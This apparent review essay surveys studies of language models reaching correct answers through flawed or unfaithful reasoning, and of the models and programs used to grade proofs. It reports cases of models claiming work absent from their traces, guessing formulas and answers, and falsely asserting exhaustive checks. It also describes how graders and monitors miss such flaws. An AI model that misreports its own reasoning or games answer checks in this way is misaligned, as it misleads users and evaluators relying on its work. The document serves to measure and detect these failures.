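A flawed solution is harder to catch if it claims to have done the missing work. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such flaws in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They selected 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer. A language model then searched these for obviously invalid deductions that advanced the solution without being acknowledged in the trace, and the researchers reviewed its findings by hand.

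One problem is to find all positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives c² = 3.5. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, although the trace contains no such examination.

The conclusion is still correct. If n is at least 3, the equation forces b to be even, then a, then c. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, whose numbers must also be even, and positive integers can't be halved forever. For n = 2, the same argument works with divisibility by 3.

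Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed at least one such shortcut in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions, or 19 percent. With extended thinking on, they confirmed shortcuts in 5 of 114, or 4 percent. DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 had 3 in 81, and its reasoning model R1 had 2 in 172. Of two Qwen models, the reasoning model also had the lower rate. The researchers regard these rates as lower bounds.

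If shortcuts on these problems often lead to wrong answers, the theory in the previous section would predict the lower rates for reasoning models. The lower rates don't prove the theory, because the paired models differ in more than their reward.

Arcuschin and colleagues call these steps unfaithful, partly because Claude could recognize the errors in them. In a separate conversation, it classified 17 of the 21 confirmed steps as clearly illogical, compared with 88 of the other 1,240 steps in its solutions. But a model that recognizes an error when asked may not have noticed it while writing. A trace that jumps from one failed case to a general rule may be a faithful record of a guess. The "careful examination" is a stronger example of unfaithfulness, since it describes work that appears nowhere.

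### Shortcuts in eleven models

The largest of these audits is the study of solution hacking by Ren and colleagues, which covers mathematics, physics and chemistry. To decide whether a solution with a correct answer is a hack, they ask whether

- the shortcut replaces a step that the problem was designed to test;
- it bypasses the intended ability, as opposed to using that ability in another legitimate way;
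- the reasoning establishes the answer, or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

Only the last of these concerns soundness. The others concern what the problem was supposed to measure.

The auditors sort hacks into numerical search, enumeration, pattern guessing, formula guessing, answer guessing and a category for the rest. In one case of pattern guessing, a model listed the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 of a sequence and adopted the formula for rounded-down multiples of the golden ratio because the terms resembled them. Another model, asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, abandoned its analysis of the tension and answered from memory that it was a parabola. In chemistry, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81 percent metal. It proposed thallium sulfate from memory, confirmed the percentage and stopped without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87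 percent) or the nitrate (77 percent), which would have ruled them out.

Ren and colleagues had 21 experts label 300 solutions to hard problems, with one expert per solution. The experts marked 35 percent as hacked. The team used these labels to tune a judge, a panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) that decided by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, so when one of the three had written a solution, it counted as hacked only if the other two agreed that it was.

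The panel then examined 3,528 solutions from eleven models. Among answers that counted as correct, it judged between 8.2 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1 percent (GPT-4.1) to be hacked. GPT-4.1 is an old model that the team included as a weak reference, and it answered only 10 percent of the problems correctly. For the other nine models, the share judged hacked ranged from 11.0 to 28.8 percent. It was 21.0 percent for GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the eleven.

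The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 percent at competition level and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult expert-written questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although a hack by definition has a correct one. They therefore show how often models take shortcuts as problems get harder, not how many correct answers are flawed.

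A newer version of a model can take shortcuts more often than the one before it. On a fixed set of 289 problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5 to 37.0 percent across successive GPT models and from 20.7 to 13.4 percent across successive Gemini models. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3 percent in version 4.5 to 20.4 percent in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2 percent in version 4.8. All eleven models in the main audit date from August 2026 or earlier, and because rates can rise again like this, it is risky to apply the audit's results to newer models.

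### Does the judge overcount or undercount?

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel misses more hacks than it wrongly reports. They compared its verdicts with 293 expert labels. It caught 63 of the 103 solutions experts had called hacked (61 percent) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean ones (17 percent).

Whether a judge like this counts too few hacks or too many depends on how common hacks are. If the true share is π, the judge flags

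0.61π + 0.17(1 − π).

The share of hacked solutions the judge reports equals the true share, π, when π is about 0.30. If half of all solutions are hacked, the judge reports only 39 percent. If one in ten is hacked, it reports 21 percent, about twice the true share. With these error rates, the published figures would be lower bounds only where the true share exceeds about 30 percent, and for most of the leading models' correct answers the share is below that.

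But the error rates can't be the same everywhere. A judge that wrongly flagged 17 percent of clean solutions could not have flagged only 2.2 percent on easy problems or 8.2 percent of Gemini's correct answers. One likely reason for the difference is that the team deliberately included many solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so the sample of 300 probably contained unusually many clean solutions that look suspicious.

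Ren and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for this selection. They calculated how often experts confirmed the earlier judge's flags and how often experts found hacks in solutions the judge had passed, then applied both rates to all solutions from three strong models. The estimated share of solutions with hacks rose from 31 to about 37 percent in mathematics, from 13 to 22 percent in physics and from 21 to 38 percent in chemistry. This is better evidence of undercounting than the panel's error rates. However, the estimate covers hard problems and includes wrong answers, so it doesn't show that 8.2 percent is a lower bound for Gemini's correct answers.

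The tone of a solution can also mislead the judge. One model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. The judge accepted the claim, and an expert later found the error by doing the arithmetic.

The scoring was also lenient. A number within 5 percent of the reference answer counted as correct, and the instructions to the scoring model give 981 as an acceptable match for 979. An estimate could therefore receive credit on a problem with one exact answer.

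### False steps and missing steps

A "hacked" solution can be sound, as the search for six consecutive primes was. But most of the hacks can't have been conclusive searches like that one, since numerical search and enumeration together made up 16 percent of the hacks in mathematics and less than 6 percent in physics and chemistry.

Formula guessing made up 44 percent of hacks in mathematics and 66 percent in physics. If a model recalls a true formula and applies it correctly, its argument is sound in the logician's sense, but the solution gives a reader no reason to believe the formula. Mathematics graders usually treat that as a gap, at least when the problem asks for the formula's derivation.

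In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from HLE, and recorded the first false statement in each. They took the opposite approach to gaps and did not count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error. Under this rule, o3-mini-high's true but unproved conjecture would have passed.

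Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16 percent) contained a false step. Most of these errors were harmless. In eight solutions, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea that it later dropped. Seven errors were in supplementary remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the requested result. Only two solutions (1.3 percent) had a false step in the argument that supported the answer. In one, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers one of its resonance frequencies. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "lowers". The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

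Locating such errors is difficult even for physicists. Human annotations and separate annotations by language models agreed 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 flawed positives. Yeadon and colleagues also judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, and used corrected answers in their study. An audit that relies on the original answers will misclassify some solutions even before their steps are checked.

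*Reasoning Jury* (2026), which had a panel of models list the defects in traces, also found that serious flaws were much rarer than minor ones. On the 2026 AIME competition, correct solutions by the model nemotron-3-super had an average of 0.99 defects, of which the panel considered 0.17 fatal, so at most 17 percent of these solutions contained a fatal defect. Solutions with wrong answers had an average of 2.31 defects.

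False steps and shortcuts overlap, but not completely. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on 226 correct solutions from their own study. It found an error in 93 of the 109 hacked solutions, which relied on shortcuts, and in 62 of the 117 clean ones. An auditor who looks for only one of these problems will therefore pass some solutions that have the other.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

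Asking models to stop taking shortcuts should produce more derivations if the shortcuts are a habit, but fewer answers if the models take them because they can't derive the answer. Ren and colleagues tried four instructions on hard problems with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 1,008 solutions. Each instruction allowed the model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest required the model to name its method in advance, derive the answer only by that method and mark every key step as derived or guessed.

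In the table, the last column is calculated from the others, and all figures are percentages.

| Instruction | Correct | Correct and not hacked | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5 | 34.7 | 0 | 41.5 |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| Prove that the answer is necessary | 37.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 | 45.0 |
| Explain the grading rule, allow justified searches | 39.8 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 45.8 |
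| Commit to a method in advance | 33.3 | 31.3 | 22.5 | 43.0 |

The share of correct, unhacked answers never rose by more than 0.4 points. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models mostly could not derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts. This is reasonable for the hardest problems, but not for all of them. On competition mathematics, instructing the models to prove necessity raised the share of correct, unhacked answers from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, so the models could have avoided some of those shortcuts.

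The strict instruction to commit to a method also cut accuracy by 8.2 points, and 3.4 of those points were answers that the judge would have accepted as properly derived. Claude Opus 4.7 lost the most, with its share of correct, unhacked answers falling from 41.2 to 33.0 percent, while Gemini barely changed. The list of forbidden shortcuts removed 3.3 points of hacked answers without a similar loss of properly derived ones.

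The strictest instruction also did not make the remaining answers much more trustworthy. Of the answers given, 43.0 percent were correct, compared with 41.5 percent before. The milder instructions did slightly better. The fall in hacks may also be partly cosmetic, because the team developed the instructions and the judge from the same expert labels, and a model can follow such an instruction by making a guess look more like a derivation.

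### How often shortcuts succeed

The theory of outcome rewards depends on how often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, which most audits don't report. An audit limited to correct answers can't measure this rate because it leaves out the cases where flawed reasoning led to a wrong answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues collected a little of this evidence when they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve the 13 problems with confirmed shortcuts two more times. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut. Only five of those had the right answer, compared with eight of the nine without a shortcut. In the notation of the previous section, this puts β near 0.29 and α near 0.89. Both estimates come from very few solutions, on problems that had already produced shortcuts.

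Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measured something similar on a larger scale in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from small open models and calculated how often a trace with at least one detected failure still reached the correct answer. For text-only reasoning models, the figure was 41 percent on MATH-500, 17 percent on a broad knowledge test and 11 percent on logic questions. GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labeling, so it may have looked harder for faults in wrong solutions, which would make these figures too low.

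In some settings, weak reasoning succeeds much more often. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models could follow a specified rule for interpreting negation in logic puzzles. In some puzzles the rules had no consistent solution, but a model that missed this could still choose the right option by ordinary deduction. A Qwen model answered 23 of these puzzles correctly but only once stated that the rules had no consistent solution, and Llama 3 answered 25 correctly without ever stating it. Nearly all the correct answers from leading models stated it.

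Ren and colleagues' published figures allow the closest available comparison for the leading models. Their panel also judged solutions with wrong answers, so one can calculate how often each model was correct when it took a shortcut and when it did not.

| Model | Correct with a shortcut | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 49% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 42% |
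| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 14% |

The right-hand column includes failed derivations, so this comparison determines which strategy an outcome reward favors. However, the theory compares attempts at the same problem, and these averages cover different problems. If models take shortcuts mainly on problems they find difficult, the table understates how well shortcuts do relative to derivations. Even without adjusting for this, a reward for correct answers on problems like these would push Gemini 3.1 Pro towards derivations but give Claude Opus 4.7 almost no incentive to use them.

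## Benchmarks that grade the whole proof, and how far graders can be trusted

An audit looks for flaws after the final answer has already earned its mark. A benchmark can instead give the marks for the derivation itself. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest high-school students, shows how much this changes. It asks for every positive integer k such that

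[C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k] / (n+1)

is a whole number for all positive integers n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n.

For n = 2 the sum is 2^k + 2, which is divisible by 3 only when k is even. This rules out every odd k and suggests the answer "all even k", which is correct. It does not show that even values of k work for n = 3, 4 and so on, which is the hard part. A benchmark that checks only the answer would give this guess full marks, while an olympiad grader would give it few, if any, of the seven points.

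Many olympiad problems state the conclusion, so there is no answer to guess, but someone has to judge the argument. Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a blog post on training models to write proofs, points out that proofs are right or wrong in principle but very hard to evaluate, because a written proof is only a sketch meant to convince readers that they could fill in the details. A model can therefore still get credit for a bluff if the grader accepts it.

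### Proof scores in 2025 and 2026

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six USAMO problems. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experienced olympiad competitors graded each solution. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8.0 and 10.3, and the other seven models scored 2.0 or less. Leading models already matched top human competitors in contests with numerical answers.

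No model averaged more than 0.3 points on Problem 5. One model, QwQ, found that all even k satisfy the condition but boxed only k = 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. They also found that models often extended patterns from small cases without proof, which can work when only a number is required. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

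*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, and counted a proof only if all of it was correct. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 59 and 59.5 percent, and the other eight models scored between 14 and 37 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, which makes its lead less certain. Guo and colleagues compared 240 of its verdicts with human ones and found high agreement. When the verdicts differed, the judge was usually too strict. For instance, it marked a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even though the theorem was used correctly.

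A program can replace the judge if the proofs are simple enough. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a small formal language for propositional logic, and a program looked for the first real error in each. Three of the models show how differently the two kinds of test can rank them:

| Model | MATH-500 (answers only) | One proof-writing task |
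|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |

The strongest prover lost nothing, and the other two lost more than 40 points. The two tests used different problems, so the marking does not explain the whole drop. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often make invalid inferences that they reject when shown them separately, so such errors do not come from ignorance of the rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same with many of its shortcuts on Putnam problems.

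By the summer of 2026, the gap had closed on olympiad problems for the strongest models. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. The grading was harsher than in the contest, since a proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. Each attempt was audited by a frontier model other than the one that wrote it, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. None of the 18 runs by weaker models solved Problem 3. The software around a model also mattered. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its developer's own agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

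MathArena, a platform that had graded models on olympiads since 2025, has retired its contest benchmarks in favor of questions from recent research papers, as Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that in June 2026 the best model scored only 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen research problems. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the expert graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were borderline by that standard, so even a score based on experts' close reading was not completely precise.

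### Models as graders

First Proof's graders met for two days to judge the answers to ten problems. Developers who want to grade thousands of proofs use models. Petrov and colleagues tried three models as graders, giving each a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. The table shows total scores out of 42 for five of the 11 solvers.

| Solver | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
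|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

QwQ would have ranked first if o3-mini had done the grading, although the experts judged its proofs nearly worthless. The scores from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but it was biased toward solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them about 41 percent more points.

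Newer graders are better but still fall short of experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the same six problems, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 models tested reached 0.70 with the expert grades, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best score was 0.53.

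Taking the most common grade from 16 attempts improved agreement by only about 5 percent, as one would expect if a model makes the same mistake each time. With that method, Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.4 points too many out of 7 and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 too few. Ospanov and colleagues raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 by having it argue for every possible grade and then judge the arguments. They planted subtle errors in the proofs, so the same graders may do better on ordinary ones.

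*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an official contest entry that lets us check model graders under realistic conditions. The system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote its IMO 2026 proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The official graders gave it 30 points, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifier had estimated about 32 points, as did a separate panel of models afterwards. Since the four solved problems account for 28 points, the model graders gave the two failed proofs about four points in total, twice the official score.

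Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the graders share. Their verifier collects 16 judgments of each proof and accepts it only if all 16 are favorable. If each judgment had an independent 50% chance of missing a fatal flaw, all 16 would miss it in about one of every 65,000 flawed proofs. But if they all overlook the same thing, the other 15 judgments add almost nothing to the first. Searching makes this worse, because the system wrote 384 proofs per problem in its first round and kept those its verifier rated highest, which gave an invalid proof many chances to get through.

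### Flawed solutions with the right answer

For the question of heuristics, the hardest solutions to grade are flawed positives, because everything about the result looks right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test consisting only of such solutions, which they call Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, or VAIR. They started from problems with correct solutions, mostly grade-school word problems and competition questions, and spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways while keeping the answer:

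- They deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information nobody had given.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They removed an essential step.
- They had a model write a circular argument that merely asserts the answer.

Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3 after seeing six graded examples. Any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Nine models also graded two control sets, one of sound solutions with right answers and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers.

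On the two controls, every model passed at least 90.5 percent of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4 percent of the flawed ones with wrong answers. The models also solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems themselves. On flawed solutions with right answers, OpenAI's older o1 caught 25.2 percent, GPT-5 caught 51.6 percent and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4 percent. Sun and colleagues tested six models in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, and GPT-5.4 did worst at 47.9 percent.

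In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. In a circular solution, the student cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and explained that the student's reasoning was equivalent to t + 2t = 60, although the student had not derived anything like that equation.

Other cases are more debatable. In one shuffled solution to a problem about finishing a 52-hour show, the student works out every day's hours correctly but writes the final subtraction first. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks. A teacher might do the same, since a reader can reorder the steps without adding anything. The instructions told graders to treat such solutions as flawed, so the model did fail the task, but part of the low score comes from a strict definition of a flaw. Models caught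 most circular arguments and did worst on missing steps, where human graders were close to chance too.

Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to 195 American adults with at least a secondary education. The participants solved 80.8 percent of the problems and caught 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers, a much smaller gap between solving and grading than any model showed. But they worked only on problems derived from the grade-school set, while the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems and did worse on those. The participants also wrongly marked down 17 percent of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5 percent for the models. The best model now catches more flaws than these participants did and raises fewer false alarms.

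### Why knowing the answer can bias a grader

A grader can have the correct answer because someone supplied it or because it solved the problem first. In the VAIR test, the models' traces, or summaries of those traces, frequently show the model working out its own answer and comparing it with the student's. This comparison catches nearly every wrong answer but no flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Sun and colleagues call the result an answer confirmation bias.

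They tested the explanation on four open models by taking flawed solutions that each model had passed and adding one to the final answer, leaving the flawed reasoning unchanged. The models now rejected between 50.5 and 87.3 percent of the solutions. Replacing only the model's internal representation of the answer, without changing the text, had a similar effect. The correct answer had clearly helped the flawed solutions pass. The models may still have missed the original flaw, though, because the changed answer contradicts the steps before it, which gives them a new error to find.

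This bias distorts β, the probability that an invalid trace reaches the right answer, on which the theory of outcome rewards depends. Suppose 100 traces are invalid and 60 end in a correct answer, so β is 0.60. A grader with GPT-5's 51.6 percent catch rate would find 31 of those 60. If it caught 97.4 percent of the invalid traces with wrong answers, it would find 39 of the other 40. β would then appear to be 0.44, or 31 of the 70 flagged traces. This estimate would understate how often heuristics succeed and overstate how much outcome training favors valid reasoning. Sound solutions wrongly flagged as invalid would push the estimate back up, by an amount that depends on how many sound solutions there are.

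Hiding all reference material from the grader is not an obvious remedy. In Ospanov and colleagues' experiment, most models agreed better with experts when they had a correct proof and a marking scheme, although some smaller ones did worse. A reference proof gives the grader steps to look for, not just a final answer to match. Even if the answer is hidden, a capable grader can work it out when the problem is easy.

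### Checking the steps of engineering solutions

Engineering solutions can be checked more mechanically, because most steps produce a number. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 problem templates written as computer programs. Each program picks realistic values, writes a question and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity. The researchers could then recompute the arithmetic a model showed and have another model judge the remaining steps against the correct ones.

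Two of the best models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, both scored about 99 percent on final answers, but the arithmetic check flagged a displayed calculation in 0.6 percent of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3 percent of Claude's. Claude also showed more calculations per solution, so there were more for the check to flag. Of the 189 flags that experts decided on, 171 were real errors.

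The checks missed far more errors than they falsely reported. In a separate study, three experts labeled every step of 300 solutions by five other models. The arithmetic check and the model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. Gull and colleagues also planted 60 solutions that state a rule wrongly but reach the correct answer. The mechanical checks caught none of them, since recomputing arithmetic can't reveal that a solution gives the wrong reason for the right calculation. Each of four model judges caught at most a third.

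### From a grader's errors to a measured rate

The calculation for the judge of hacked solutions also works in reverse. If a grader catches a share s of flawed solutions, wrongly flags a share f of sound ones and reports that a share q are flawed, the true share is

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

When flaws are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the grader's false alarm rate. Suppose a grader catches 52 percent of flawed positives and flags 10 percent of a model's correct answers as flawed. If it wrongly flags 9.5 percent of sound solutions, the highest rate consistent with the VAIR controls, the true share of flawed answers is about 1 percent. If it wrongly flags 3 percent, the true share is about 14 percent. A few points of uncertainty about the false alarm rate can therefore make the difference between a negligible problem and a serious one. This uncertainty alone could explain some of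 the wide disagreement among audits.

Grading errors also make individual verdicts less reliable. If 5 percent of a model's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, a grader that catches 83 percent of those and wrongly flags 9.5 percent of the rest will be mistaken in about two-thirds of the cases it flags.

The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by s − f, provided that the error rates are the same for both. With s = 0.52 and f = 0.095, a true difference of 20 points appears as 8.5. But the error rates usually differ, since they depend on who wrote the solution and what kinds of flaw it contains. No single correction would therefore have fixed the o3-mini grades in the earlier table, which ranked QwQ first.

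### Watching when the model commits to an answer

Another kind of detector measures when the model settled on its answer, rather than whether the steps look valid. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut a trace off after each step, prompt the model to answer at that point and measure the entropy of its probabilities. Low entropy means that the probabilities are concentrated on particular outputs, so the model has largely committed to them. If it commits near the start, the later steps may have played no part in choosing the answer.

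To get examples, they planted shortcuts. In one setting, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, which was correct. In another, the question numbers of training problems were their answers. In a third, the scoring program also accepted any number divisible by 5. A trace counted as shortcut reasoning if its answer passed with the shortcut in place and failed without it.

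With the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, the detector scored a random shortcut trace as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 80, 86 and 90 percent of the time in the three settings, compared with 50 percent by chance. It did better than GPT-4o reading the traces, as expected if the written steps look plausible. On questions about code, the figures for the first two settings were 71 and 73 percent.

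This evidence is more about faithfulness than validity. A model that recognizes an easy problem may commit to an answer at once and then write a valid derivation, while one that extends a pattern from a few cases may grow confident only gradually. Zhang and colleagues also knew which shortcut they had planted, and nobody has shown that early commitment reveals shortcuts that weren't planted, such as a remembered formula. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

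### Problems on which every claimed proof is wrong

BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's current benchmarks, avoids most of the difficulty of grading. It asks a model to try to prove a statement that recent research has refuted, such as a conjecture with a new counterexample. Any claimed proof must be invalid, so the grader only has to recognize whether the model claims to have one, without following the mathematics or confirming a correct-looking result.

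In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. On a companion benchmark with numerical answers, GPT-6.1 Sol also labeled every answer it got wrong as a guess. Dekoninck and colleagues present these results as a measure of reliability, and they are a large change from 2025, when models almost always claimed success. They don't directly measure the validity of proofs of true statements, where a model can still reach the right conclusion by an invalid step.

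## Experiments in which a program checks every step

Some researchers generate artificial exercises and record every quantity and what it depends on, so that a program instead of a grader can check each step a model writes. The drawback is that the exercises are simple and the models trained on them are small.

### Word problems with a known structure

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, a practically unlimited supply of synthetic problems modeled on grade-school mathematics. Each sentence states one quantity, either as a number or in terms of other quantities, and the sentences come in random order. Some quantities are not stated but follow from a hierarchy, such as habitats that contain animals, which contain organs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. The number of operations in the solution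 measures a problem's difficulty.

Puduppully and colleagues give this example, reworded here for clarity:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

How many organs does a salt marsh have? The solution takes five operations and ignores the walruses:

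1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The program accepts a trace as valid if it passes four checks.

| Check | A change that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Every symbol has a definition earlier in the trace | Putting step 4 before step 3, so that Q has no value yet |
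| Each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes | Writing m = A + w in step 4 |
| The arithmetic is right modulo 23 | Writing 21 × 16 = 15 |
| The trace ends with the quantity the question asks for | Stopping after step 4 |

The second check is stricter than most teachers would be. The problem says that A and Q are equal, and both are 21, so A + w correctly counts the organs. The program still rejects this sum because it compares the names of the quantities, not their values.

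The program is also too lenient in one respect. It does not check how a step combines its quantities, so it is slightly unsound as a test of derivations. In one problem, a model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in each lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in each crocodile. The trace passed all four checks, even though its answer was 22 instead of 20.

### The case that the models had learned to reason

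Ye and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on iGSM problems with worked solutions. It solved 99 percent of new problems of the lengths it had trained on, and most longer ones. It couldn't have memorized the solutions, because problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion different solution patterns, even ignoring names and numbers, and the researchers kept the test patterns out of the training data. The model also almost always left irrelevant quantities out of its solutions. Ye and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reason and to plan its solutions in advance.

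The score counted a correct answer only if every step also passed the checker. This standard is demanding, but it does not distinguish wrong answers from correct answers with invalid traces.

### How often correct answers had invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues separated the two. They trained a 124-million-parameter model only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps, for problems of up to 15 operations, and then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. The last column is calculated from their counts.

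| Operations | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid trace | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that reached the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 41% (20 of 49) |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% | 32% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% | 34% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% | 32% |

The last column is β from the theory of outcome rewards, the share of invalid traces that reach the correct answer, measured here without a grader. It hardly changes from 20 to 23 operations. Invalid traces became more common on longer problems, rising from about 1 percent of all traces at 15 operations to 58 percent at 23. Valid traces led to the correct answer at least 94 percent of the time at every length. Because this rate is so much higher than β, a reward for correct answers should favor valid traces on these problems.

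An invalid trace usually reached the right answer because the error made no difference. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. Of these traces, 366 had faults of form, such as a capital U where the model had defined only a lowercase u. The other 384, or 51 percent, passed every syntactic and arithmetic check and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In nearly all of them, a step used the wrong quantity:

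- In 234 traces, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result anyway.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the error carried through to the end, but the answer still came out right.
- In four, the model never used the wrong value again.

In one case where an error carried through to later steps, the model calculated the number of animals in a national park as 15 instead of 6. The question asked for 9 times the difference between this number and another that was 5 larger. That difference is 5 whatever the number of animals, so the final answer was still right.

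Lucky correct answers are unusually common in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the product zero. About 15 percent of the problems have the answer 0. The success rate of invalid traces, about one in three, is therefore specific to this kind of arithmetic. The first group of 234 may also include harmless substitutions like A for Q, which the published counts don't separate from real coincidences, so 31.6 percent may overstate how often a correct answer rested on a mistake.

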